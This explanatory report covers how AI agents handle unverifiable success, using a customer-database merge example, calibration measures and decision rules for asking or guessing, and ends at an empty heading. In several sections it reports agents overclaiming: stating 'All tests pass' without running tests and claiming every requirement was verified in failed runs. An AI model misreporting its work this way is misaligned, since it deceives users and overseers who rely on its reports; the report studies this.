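# How AI agents should act when they cannot verify their own success

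## What does it mean that an agent cannot verify its own success?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, over many steps toward a goal set by a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents in its glossary as working with little or no human oversight on tasks that have "uncertain outcomes along the way". Much of the research concerns coding agents, which write and change software, but agents also fill in forms and maintain business records. When an agent finishes, it normally sends the user a completion claim, which is a message about what it did, what it checked and whether the task is done.

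An agent often has no good grounds for claiming that it succeeded. The request may not define what counts as doing the job correctly, the result may appear somewhere the agent has no access to, or the agent may not have looked. Work on this problem comes from several fields. Software engineers ask what would justify trusting code that nobody has read, statisticians have long scored forecasters on how well their stated probabilities match what happens, and researchers on human oversight study what people do with the messages agents send them.

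### Why the final message matters

People who use agents mostly do not watch them work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did little real-time monitoring. Afterwards they spot-checked the code, skimmed the agent's summary of its changes and took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One described reading the agent's reasoning and closing summary and concluding that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and they delegated fairly small tasks. Someone who cannot read code has even less to go on than these developers did.

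An agent's final summary gives a reader little evidence about its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the automatic log of their actions in 5,115 coding sessions with real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. Brevity isn't a fault in itself, since a message that covered every action would be as long as the log. The bigger problem is that messages were almost equally sparse whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code (the difference was about 1.6 percentage points), so a reader can't treat a sparse message as a warning.

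About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass" or "the bug is fixed", which are harder to support than claims about actions. One matching log entry is enough to support "I edited the settings file", but "the bug is fixed" needs an entry for whatever action established that, which may not exist. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass" in its final message, but the log showed only text searches through the test files and no test run. The tests may well have passed, but neither the reader nor the agent could tell.

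### An agent that merges customer records

Suppose a company gives an agent write access to its customer database and the instruction "remove the duplicate customers".

"Duplicate" has at least two sensible readings, since two records could share an e-mail address or share a name and postal address. If a couple order through one family e-mail account, their records would count as duplicates under the e-mail reading, although they are two different customers. If one woman signed up twice, with her work e-mail and then her home e-mail, her records would count as duplicates only under the name-and-address reading. The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the agent needs to do the task correctly.

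Merging is also hard to undo. Once two order histories are under one customer number, the database no longer shows which record each order came from. Billing runs at the end of the month in a separate system that the agent cannot access. If the merge has broken the link between a customer and a payment method, the first sign will be a failed invoice, weeks after the agent's final message.

### Unclear criteria, unobservable outcomes and skipped checks

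The example contains different obstacles to verification, and more testing removes only some of them. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give a framework for telling them apart. In their account of software development, an agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts it. The evaluator judges P against written requirements R, under a model M of the environment in which P will run (here "model" means a set of assumptions, not a language model):

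E(P, R, M) = pass

Krentsel and colleagues describe three gaps that can make a pass misleading. In the requirement gap, the requirements R do not match what the people concerned actually want. In the model gap, the model M does not match the real world. In the evaluation gap, the evaluation E accepts work that violates R even in situations M allows for, usually because the tests did not cover those situations.

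A success criterion is the condition that makes a task count as done correctly, and the requirement gap corresponds to an unclear one. Krentsel and colleagues trace the gap to omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. The word "duplicate" is ambiguous, and the instruction also omits which phone number to keep when two merged records disagree. Checking against the instruction doesn't help, because the agent can be certain that no two records share an e-mail address and still have done the wrong job. The user may not have a rule in mind either. People often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule they are applying, and the company may never have thought about couples with a shared account until someone shows it one.

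Billing is a case of the model gap, or close to one. The agent acts on assumptions about the billing system, such as that it looks customers up by number rather than e-mail address. Even flawless reasoning from that assumption won't show the agent whether it is true. Krentsel and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover future changes in the world as well as systems the agent cannot reach, but in both cases the evidence has to come from outside the agent's reasoning. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) takes a similar approach to software that agents produce. Because verification alone closes neither the requirement gap nor the model gap, its framework relies on human approval for the requirements and on evidence from the running system for the environment.

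Both gaps can be closed for some tasks. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the correct sum is all that anyone wants from it, the requirement fits on one line, and a verifier can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Their argument that nobody can certify that the gaps are closed applies to open and changing settings, where most delegated office work takes place.

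The evaluation gap is different because more or better checking can, in principle, close it. The simplest case is when the agent could have made a check but skipped it. In the database, the agent could count the orders before and after the merge, or search again for records that still match. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built review tasks in which agents could have read every file but often did not, and found that the agents' final responses were unreliable accounts of the work.

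An agent's claim that it completed a task can be faulty in two ways, which can occur separately. An overclaim reports work or checks that the agent's own record does not support. A false success is a claim that the task is done when the final state of the system shows that it is not. An agent that says "all tests pass" without running them is overclaiming, even if every test would have passed. An agent that carefully checks its merge against the wrong definition of "duplicate" produces a false success without overclaiming.

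An agent that reads "duplicate" as "same e-mail address" will merge records by e-mail address and then check them by e-mail address, so the check will pass even if that reading is wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) documents the general problem in agents working under several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. No harness showed the agent the acceptance criterion during the run, so each agent had to construct its own and supply the evidence that it had met it. Of 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement, so the statement gave readers no warning of failure. In three of those runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something other than its work, such as a fault in its test setup. The count covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents make false claims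 overall.

An agent's tools partly determine which obstacle it faces. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, reports failures in which the agent declared a task complete without confirming that the result had persisted. For example, clicking "send" does not guarantee that a message appears in the conversation. An agent that can open the conversation but doesn't has skipped a check, whereas it has no way to observe whether the recipient understood the message. Access to a test copy of the billing system would let the agent check an outcome it otherwise could not observe.

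### The possible responses

Faced with the customer database, the agent can do any of the following.

- Ask a clarifying question, that is, a question to the user that settles what the task requires: "Should I merge people who share an e-mail address but have different names?"
- Investigate. The company's documentation may define a duplicate, or past merges may show which rule the staff followed.
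- Take a hedged action, which keeps several readings open. It could flag suspected duplicates without merging them, or draft one merge list for each reading.
- Make a best guess: pick the likeliest reading and merge on it without asking.
- Stop, and leave the database as it was.
- Report what remains uncertain, for example that it merged by e-mail address and could not test billing.

Reporting can accompany any of the other responses. If the agent guesses and says so, the user can object. An agent that asks about duplicates and gets a perfect answer still does not know whether billing works, and it can tell the user that. The other responses compete more directly with one another, because each takes the user's time, causes delay or risks damage.

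The right response depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, matches sources of uncertainty with responses: asking for clarification when an instruction has several valid readings, looking up a missing fact or deferring, and repeating queries or verifying in some other way when a tool is unreliable. A single confidence figure is therefore not enough for an agent to decide what to do. "60% likely to be right" could reflect doubt about the word "duplicate", which one question would settle, or doubt about billing, which the user may know no more about than the agent. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) makes the same distinction for chatbots, noting that users can usually clarify what they want but may not have the missing information. It also describes three poor extremes: asking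 so many questions that the user loses interest, asking none and giving a vague or very long answer that covers every possibility, and silently filling the gaps with assumptions.

### Measuring how well an agent knows

An agent's confidence is still useful for deciding which results to trust if it has good calibration and discrimination. Suppose the agent states a confidence c before anyone knows the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration is good if c matches how often the tasks succeed, so that about 70% of the tasks with c = 0.7 succeed. Discrimination is good if the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Researchers use three measures of these properties, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies all three to whole agent runs.

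The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)² over all tasks, so lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and actual success rate within groups of tasks with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one success and one failure drawn at random, the success had the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

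Take three agents that each attempt the same ten tasks and succeed on the same six.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on every task | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 on every task | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 on five tasks, all successes; 0.3 on the other five, one a success | 0.09 | 0.1 | about 0.92 |

Agent A is overconfident by 0.3 throughout. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its figures are useless for telling one task from another. Lin and colleagues note that any forecaster that always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which predictions are right. Agent C is off by 0.1 in each of its groups, since all the tasks it rated 0.9 succeeded and one in five of those it rated 0.3 did. Its AUROC is 22/24. There are 24 ways to pair one of the six successes with one of the four failures,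 and Agent C ranks 20 pairs correctly and ties on four, with each tie counting as half.

Suppose the user has time to recheck five of the ten results. With Agent C, the user would recheck the five low-confidence tasks, which contain all four failures. With Agent A or Agent B, the user may as well pick at random, and will find two failures on average. Agent C's confidence levels are therefore much more useful for deciding what to recheck, despite a small loss of calibration.

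The Brier score captures this because it depends on both properties. It equals a term set by the overall success rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures. With six successes in ten, the first term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three agents. The miscalibration penalty is 0.09 for Agent A, zero for Agent B and 0.01 for Agent C. Agent C also gets a credit of 0.16, because its two groups succeed at rates of 100% and 20%, each 40 points from the average.

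AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE. It depends only on ranking, so, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a model that inflates every confidence by the same amount keeps the same score. Lowering every confidence equally doesn't change the score either. If Agent C gave 0.6 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its AUROC would stay at 0.92 while its ECE tripled.

An AUROC of 0.92 would also be unusually good. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

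An agent needs to estimate its chance of completing the whole task, and it can't do this by multiplying its confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues show why with two steps that each succeed half the time. An agent that states 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated on each, and the product is 0.25. But the true chance of completing the task is 0.5 if both steps succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

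All of these measures also require someone to know which tasks succeeded. Benchmark designers fix the success criterion in advance and inspect the final state. For the customer database, someone would have to decide what "duplicate" meant and then wait for the end-of-month invoices.

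## When is it better to ask than to guess, hedge or stop?

An agent has to choose a response before it can know whether it has understood the request correctly. It can use a method from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. The agent assigns a value and a probability to each possible outcome of each response, then chooses the response with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

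Suppose the agent working on the customer database believes, with probability p = 0.7, that "duplicate" means "same e-mail address", and that otherwise it means "same name and postal address". A correct merge is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one is worth −20. Asking a clarifying question subtracts 3 for time and delay, and we assume for now that the user always answers correctly. The agent can also hedge by preparing two merge lists, one for each reading, from which the user picks one before anything in the database changes. Preparing and comparing the lists subtracts 4. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios between these values affect the choice.

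| Response | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier reading | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Ask, then merge | 10 − 3 | 7 |
| Draft both merges | 10 − 4 | 6 |
| Stop | nothing changes | 0 |

Asking is the best option here, and the draft is nearly as good. Guessing is only slightly better than leaving the database alone, even though the guess would be right 70% of the time, because a wrong merge does twice as much harm as a right one does good.

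To get a general rule, write R for the value of a right result, W for the value of a wrong one and k for the cost of a question. Asking is worth R − k and guessing is worth pR + (1 − p)W, so asking beats guessing when

k < (1 − p)(R − W)

Asking is better than guessing when the penalty for asking is less than the chance of a wrong guess times the difference in value between a right and a wrong guess. That difference is 30 here, so if the chance of guessing right is p = 0.7, the agent should ask rather than guess when the penalty is below 9. With the penalty fixed at 3, asking is better whenever p is below 0.9. At p = 0.95, a guess is worth 8.5, and a question would waste the user's time.

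### The value of information

The right-hand side of the rule is the value of information, meaning the improvement the agent can expect from learning the answer before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the idea into a procedure for agents. The agent gives a probability to each thing the user might want, and works out V(b), the expected value of its best action under those beliefs b. For each candidate question q it then simulates the possible answers y, revises its beliefs to b_y after each one, and averages the value of the best action that would follow:

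VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

In the database example, if guessing is the only alternative to asking, V(b) is 1. A full answer raises it to 10, so the answer is worth 9. If the draft is also an option, V(b) is already 6 without an answer, so the answer is worth only 4. An agent that compares asking with guessing alone will therefore ask too often. For example, if asking subtracted 5 from the value, it would yield 5, which is better than guessing (1) but worse than the draft (6).

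A simpler design is to have the agent ask questions until its confidence passes a fixed threshold, but the right threshold depends on the stakes and on the penalty for each question. Dong and colleagues show this with guessing games in which the right animal earned 1 point and the right medical diagnosis earned 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the simpler policies was a confidence threshold of 0.9 when the penalty was 0.01 or 0.02 points per question, a flat five questions at 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 at 0.10, and no questions at 0.20. Their own method, without any tuning, beat the best simpler policy at the three lowest penalties but lost to it at the two highest. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, compared with 0 for never asking, so it was still asking questions that lost more points than they gained.

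People's behaviour fits the rule loosely. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, describe the decision in terms of expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. In the database example, a 0.3 chance of falling 30 short gives the same 9. They asked 118 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to ask or to act when someone gave them an unclear instruction. A mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet in some scenarios and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in others. People rated asking about 20 points higher when there was some uncertainty than when there was none, but further uncertainty did not raise the rating again, and higher stakes added only 4 or 5 points. The effect of stakes looks weak, but it would make sense if asking a friend takes almost no effort, because asking is then worthwhile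 at any stakes.

### Thresholds for acting and stopping

Research on pattern recognition has its own version of the rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a classifier with a reject option, which lets it decline to classify an ambiguous pattern. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the policy for the case where an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of c, which is less than a half. The classifier should answer only when the probability of the most likely class exceeds 1 − c.

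In the database example, c is the amount by which a response falls short of a right merge, divided by 30, the shortfall of a wrong merge. A question falls short by 3, so c is 0.1 and the agent should guess only if its confidence is above 0.9, as before. The draft falls short by 4, which gives a threshold of about 0.87. Stopping falls short by 10, which gives a threshold of about 0.67. An agent that can neither ask nor draft should therefore guess if it is more than two-thirds sure, and otherwise leave the database unchanged.

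Thresholds of this kind guided a working assistant in the 1990s. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed e-mails as a user opened them and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Acting beats doing nothing above the probability

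p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where the harm is what an unwanted action costs compared with doing nothing, and the benefit is what a wanted one gains. With a harm of 20 and a benefit of 10, p* is two-thirds again. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it fills the middle: LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at intermediate ones and acted at high ones. The database example has no zone at the bottom because the user certainly wants some merge. A LookOut user might have wanted nothing, in which case even the question was a nuisance.

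The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, while doing nothing is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. The value of stopping in the database example can also change from zero. It falls below zero if a mailing goes out tonight and the duplicates left in place mean that hundreds of customers will get it twice.

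### Choosing the question

A language model can produce dozens of questions about any request, so it needs a way to rank them. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, score a question by how useful its likely answers would be. For a post on a help forum and a set of possible answers a,

value(q) = Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

where U measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. In their example, someone wants help with a setting in Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, since the person can probably answer it and the answer changes the advice. The make of the wifi card is irrelevant. A question about one exact version of the system's core is too narrow, because a "no" leaves almost everything open. The database has equivalents: asking whether two particular records belong to the same person settles one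 pair, while asking whether to merge people with the same e-mail address and different names settles the rule.

This formula ranks questions, but an agent can't use it alone to decide whether to ask any of them, since it includes neither the drawbacks of asking nor the value of acting without asking. The formula also doesn't need to find a single best question. When Rao and Daumé had pairs of technical experts choose the best of ten candidate questions, agreement was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other, with agreement of 0.87 by that looser standard.

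An agent may be able to do part of a job without asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a paper on how language models reason about incomplete preferences, draws on an older distinction between options that are best under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences and options that are best under every way. For example, two customer records with the same name, postal address and e-mail address are duplicates under both readings of "duplicate", so the agent can merge them and ask only about the rest.

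### Keeping several readings open

In the example, the draft is slightly worse than a question, but it depends less on the user being available. Suppose the user is away and the delay raises the penalty for asking to 12. Asking is then worth −2, which is less than stopping. The draft is the best option, at 6, provided that having both lists ready avoids most of the delay.

Or suppose the user answers only half of the agent's questions, and the agent guesses when no answer comes. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 − 3 = 2.5, because the interruption subtracts 3 whether or not the user answers. That is still better than guessing immediately, but far worse than the draft. LookOut withdrew its question if the user didn't answer after a while, and it waited longer when the user was more likely to want help.

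Ha (1997) describes a formal parallel to the draft in classification, called class-selective rejection. The classifier rules out only the least likely classes and keeps the others, and its decision counts as correct if the true class is among those it keeps. Keeping more classes lowers the error rate but leaves more work for whoever has to choose. Drafts have the same tradeoff, since three independent ambiguities with two readings each would require eight merge lists.

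People also weigh that burden. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Not knowing the customer's taste made them more likely to list every drink when there were few, and more likely to ask when there were many.

Another way to hedge is to do less. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because this moves the work forward and leaves little to undo. In the database case, the agent would flag suspected duplicates without merging them.

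A hedge that relies on undoing an action works only while the action's effects can still be undone. The agent could merge the records and keep a copy of the originals, so that the merge can be reversed in the database. But once billing runs at the end of the month, restoring the records will not recall invoices that went to the wrong people. The merge is fully reversible only if someone finds the error before then.

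### What the simple rule leaves out

Requests usually leave out several details, and many are not worth asking about. If two merged records disagree about a phone number, and keeping the wrong one does the user 2 units of harm, then even a 50% chance of error makes the answer worth only 1 unit. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The type of wood in the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. An assistant has to predict which missing details would cause harm, because the user has not said.

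When an instruction has two serious gaps, an agent that considers only one question at a time may stop when it should ask about both. Suppose the instruction also leaves out which payment method to keep, again with a likelier option at 0.7, and that an error on either point makes the whole merge wrong. Guessing both is worth −5.3, since both guesses are right only 49% of the time. Asking about one and guessing the other is worth −2. Asking about both is worth 10 − 6 = 4. An agent that looks only one question ahead will compare −2 with the 0 for stopping, and stop. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, REVOIR, which estimates the value of one question at a time. Putting both questions in one message would avoid the problem.

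How much a question burdens the user is also hard to pin down. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty and call this a first approximation, but a tenth interruption probably annoys people more than the first. Timing matters too. LookOut's users preferred to spend longer on a long message before accepting help with it, so the program learned to wait. But an agent that waits too long to ask may have to redo work based on a misreading of the request.

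Users can give wrong answers. If the answer is right only nine times in ten and the agent follows it, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 3 = 4, less than the draft is worth. A merge list may help the user notice the mistake, for example by showing them a couple who share an account.

The agent's own probabilities may be wrong too, and overconfidence does more harm here than underconfidence. If the agent puts p at 0.95 when it is really 0.7, it guesses and gets 1 instead of the 7 it would get by asking, a loss of 6. If it puts p at 0.7 when it is really 0.95, it asks and gets 7 instead of the 8.5 it would get by guessing, a loss of 1.5. An agent with unreliable probabilities should therefore lean towards asking at these stakes.

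A single adjustment to the threshold may not be enough. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. If a classifier overrates one class and underrates another, no single threshold gives the best policy, but a separate threshold for each class can come closer. They classified optical and radar images of farmland by ground cover, and separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rate. They set the thresholds on their test data, which favours the more flexible rule, but the same reasoning applies to agents. An agent that judges file formats well but business definitions badly should ask sooner about the definitions.

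The values so far count only the user. Horvitz defines expected value as value to the user, and in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' framework the agent shares the user's reward function. But the merge also affects the people in the database. If the agent combines a couple's accounts, each may see what the other has ordered. Suppose a wrong merge does 30 worth of harm to customers on top of the 20 to the user. The expected value of guessing falls to −8, and the agent should now ask unless it is at least 95% sure. Even a clear answer from the user doesn't establish what the agent should do, because an answer can suit the company and still be bad for its customers.

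Some people delegate so that nobody will ask them anything. For them, the burden of a question might be 12 even when they are at their desk, and guessing would be better than asking. Choosing between two lists is also a chore, but its burden would have to rise from 4 to more than 9 before guessing became better. A wrong merge would still do these users as much harm. It helps to settle the matter in advance, as LookOut did by letting users set their own thresholds for asking and acting. Dong and colleagues add that users should always be able to decline a question and tell the agent to go ahead.

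### The case for guessing and stating the assumption

The best argument for guessing is that a question burdens the user every time, whereas a correction is needed only when the guess was wrong. Suppose the agent merges by e-mail address, keeps a copy of the original records and opens its final message with "I treated records with the same e-mail address as duplicates." If that was wrong, the user says so, and having to undo and redo the merge reduces its value by 4. If the user catches every wrong guess, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 8.8, which is better than the 7 from asking. The user may also give a better answer after seeing the finished merge than in response to an abstract question about definitions.

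REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and taking a correction afterwards. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with language models playing the users. In one version the agent's answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections) when corrections were possible, while the other methods needed more. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR did nearly as well as an agent that always asked, with about an eleventh of the questions, so most of that agent's questions had added little.

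Those simulated users knew what they wanted and checked every answer against it, but real users may check less carefully. If the user catches a fraction d of the wrong guesses, guessing with a stated assumption is worth 1 + 7.8d. That is as good as asking only if d is at least 0.77, and as good as the draft only if d is at least 0.64. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that the developers they interviewed skimmed their agents' summaries and relied on passing tests, which would not expose a misread request if the agent wrote the tests to fit its misreading. Wrong guesses are harder to catch in a long list of assumptions. An agent that makes five independent guesses, each 90% likely to be right, will get at least one wrong 41% of the time, and the user then has to find which.

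Stating the assumption doesn't make the guess worth more if nobody can undo the merge. Without the copy of the original records, the guess is still worth 1, and the user only learns sooner what went wrong. The same is true if the harm reaches customers before the user reads the message. In those cases the agent should state its assumption and wait for a reply before acting, which amounts to asking.

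The approach also depends on the agent knowing it has made an assumption. If the agent never considered that "duplicate" could mean anything except "same e-mail address", it won't ask about that assumption or report it.

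## What do developers tell agents to do, and how often do deployed agents ask?

How readily an agent asks depends partly on its training, and the companies that train agents publish some of their aims. Their documents cover the same tradeoffs as an expected-value calculation, using principles and examples instead of numbers.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026. Under these values, the model should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and work with care. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement when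 their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that an agent should by default get on with its task, filling in details the instruction leaves out while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The agent should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and cause few bad surprises. It should balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and well, but OpenAI deliberately gives no formula for doing so. In the customer database, these considerations favour flagging suspected duplicates over merging records straight away, but they don't settle whether the agent should ask what "duplicate" means.

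The October 2026 version goes further. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version, describes one of the Spec's examples, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying if the bank details have changed. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If past merges suggest that staff match customers by e-mail address, the agent can treat that as evidence, but a written instruction to match by name takes priority.

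The Spec allows an agent either to ask the user or to state its assumption and proceed. Stating an assumption protects the user only while someone can still undo the action, so the agent has to judge which option is safe.

According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the new version with the old one, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and should seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. Drafting one merge list for each reading of the request would fit this guidance well. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

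Each rule in the Spec has an authority level, which determines who can override it. Users and developers cannot override root-level rules. A user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, while hints in the context can be enough to override a guideline. In the February 2025 version, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions was only a guideline, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A weak default makes some sense for questions, because many people delegate work to avoid being asked about it.

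In the new version, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice, given what users could already authorise. Under a related rule that remains at root level, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

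The new version also drops a useful distinction between misreading a task and making mistakes while carrying it out. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to handle misreadings by working out which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and by asking questions as appropriate. The remedies for mistakes in execution included controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. The new version puts both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. The distinction matters in practice because a question to the user can correct a misreading of "duplicate" but won't reveal a bug in the merge script.

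Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bill-paying example seems open to it, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. The word "duplicate" is a harder case because it doesn't look alarming.

The Spec is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, or produce behaviour that looks right in training but goes wrong in new situations.

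### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for Claude, its family of models. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic writes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It regards the ability to recognise and act on uncertainty as a safety property that complements permission systems and human oversight.

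This puts Anthropic's default somewhat nearer to asking than OpenAI's. Both companies want a model to respond to ambiguity, but OpenAI also lets it state an assumption instead of asking, and by default wants agents to fill in the gaps. Anthropic's sentence isn't a complete rule, though, because it doesn't cover how much an ambiguity has to matter before Claude should ask about it.

### How often Claude Code asks

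The same study has data on what Claude does in practice. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The figures on questions come from 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude classified them by difficulty and by what happened.

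Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more on harder tasks, but the increase was smaller. The study counts by turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Since Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted, it probably stopped to ask in more than 5% of turns overall.

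Claude asks more often on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes to suggest that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", using "calibration" more loosely than statisticians do. But Claude might ask more often only because harder tasks involve more decisions, without asking more questions per decision. Difficulty is also different from ambiguity. Making a program run twice as fast can be hard even though the success criterion is clear. The request "remove the duplicate customers" is technically easy but doesn't specify what counts as a duplicate.

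The company also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The rate doesn't measure whether the answers improved the work, so an agent that asked a useless question in every turn would score higher than one that asked only when the answer mattered.

### Why it stops

Claude also grouped the reasons for stopping. The most common ones were these:

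| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

Only the 13% are clearly questions about what the task requires, though some of the 35% probably are too. Choosing between two ways of storing customer records doesn't change what counts as success if they differ only in technical detail, but it does if one of them discards old phone numbers. The share of stops that dealt with an unclear success criterion could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 48%.

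The 21% are closer to the problem of outcomes an agent can't observe. For example, an agent may need the user to run a program on another machine and report the error. Missing credentials are a similar obstacle, but the user can remove it for the rest of the task by supplying them.

In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code probably should have asked a question in some of these cases and probably made a mistake that no question would have revealed in others, but the category combines the two. Users interrupted another 17% of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through.

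Offering a choice of approaches also helps only if the user can choose between them. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Such a user can say whether a couple who share an e-mail account should count as one customer, but may have no basis for choosing between two database designs. The agent then needs to explain how the designs would differ for the business, or choose one itself.

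### Question tools, plan modes and permission prompts

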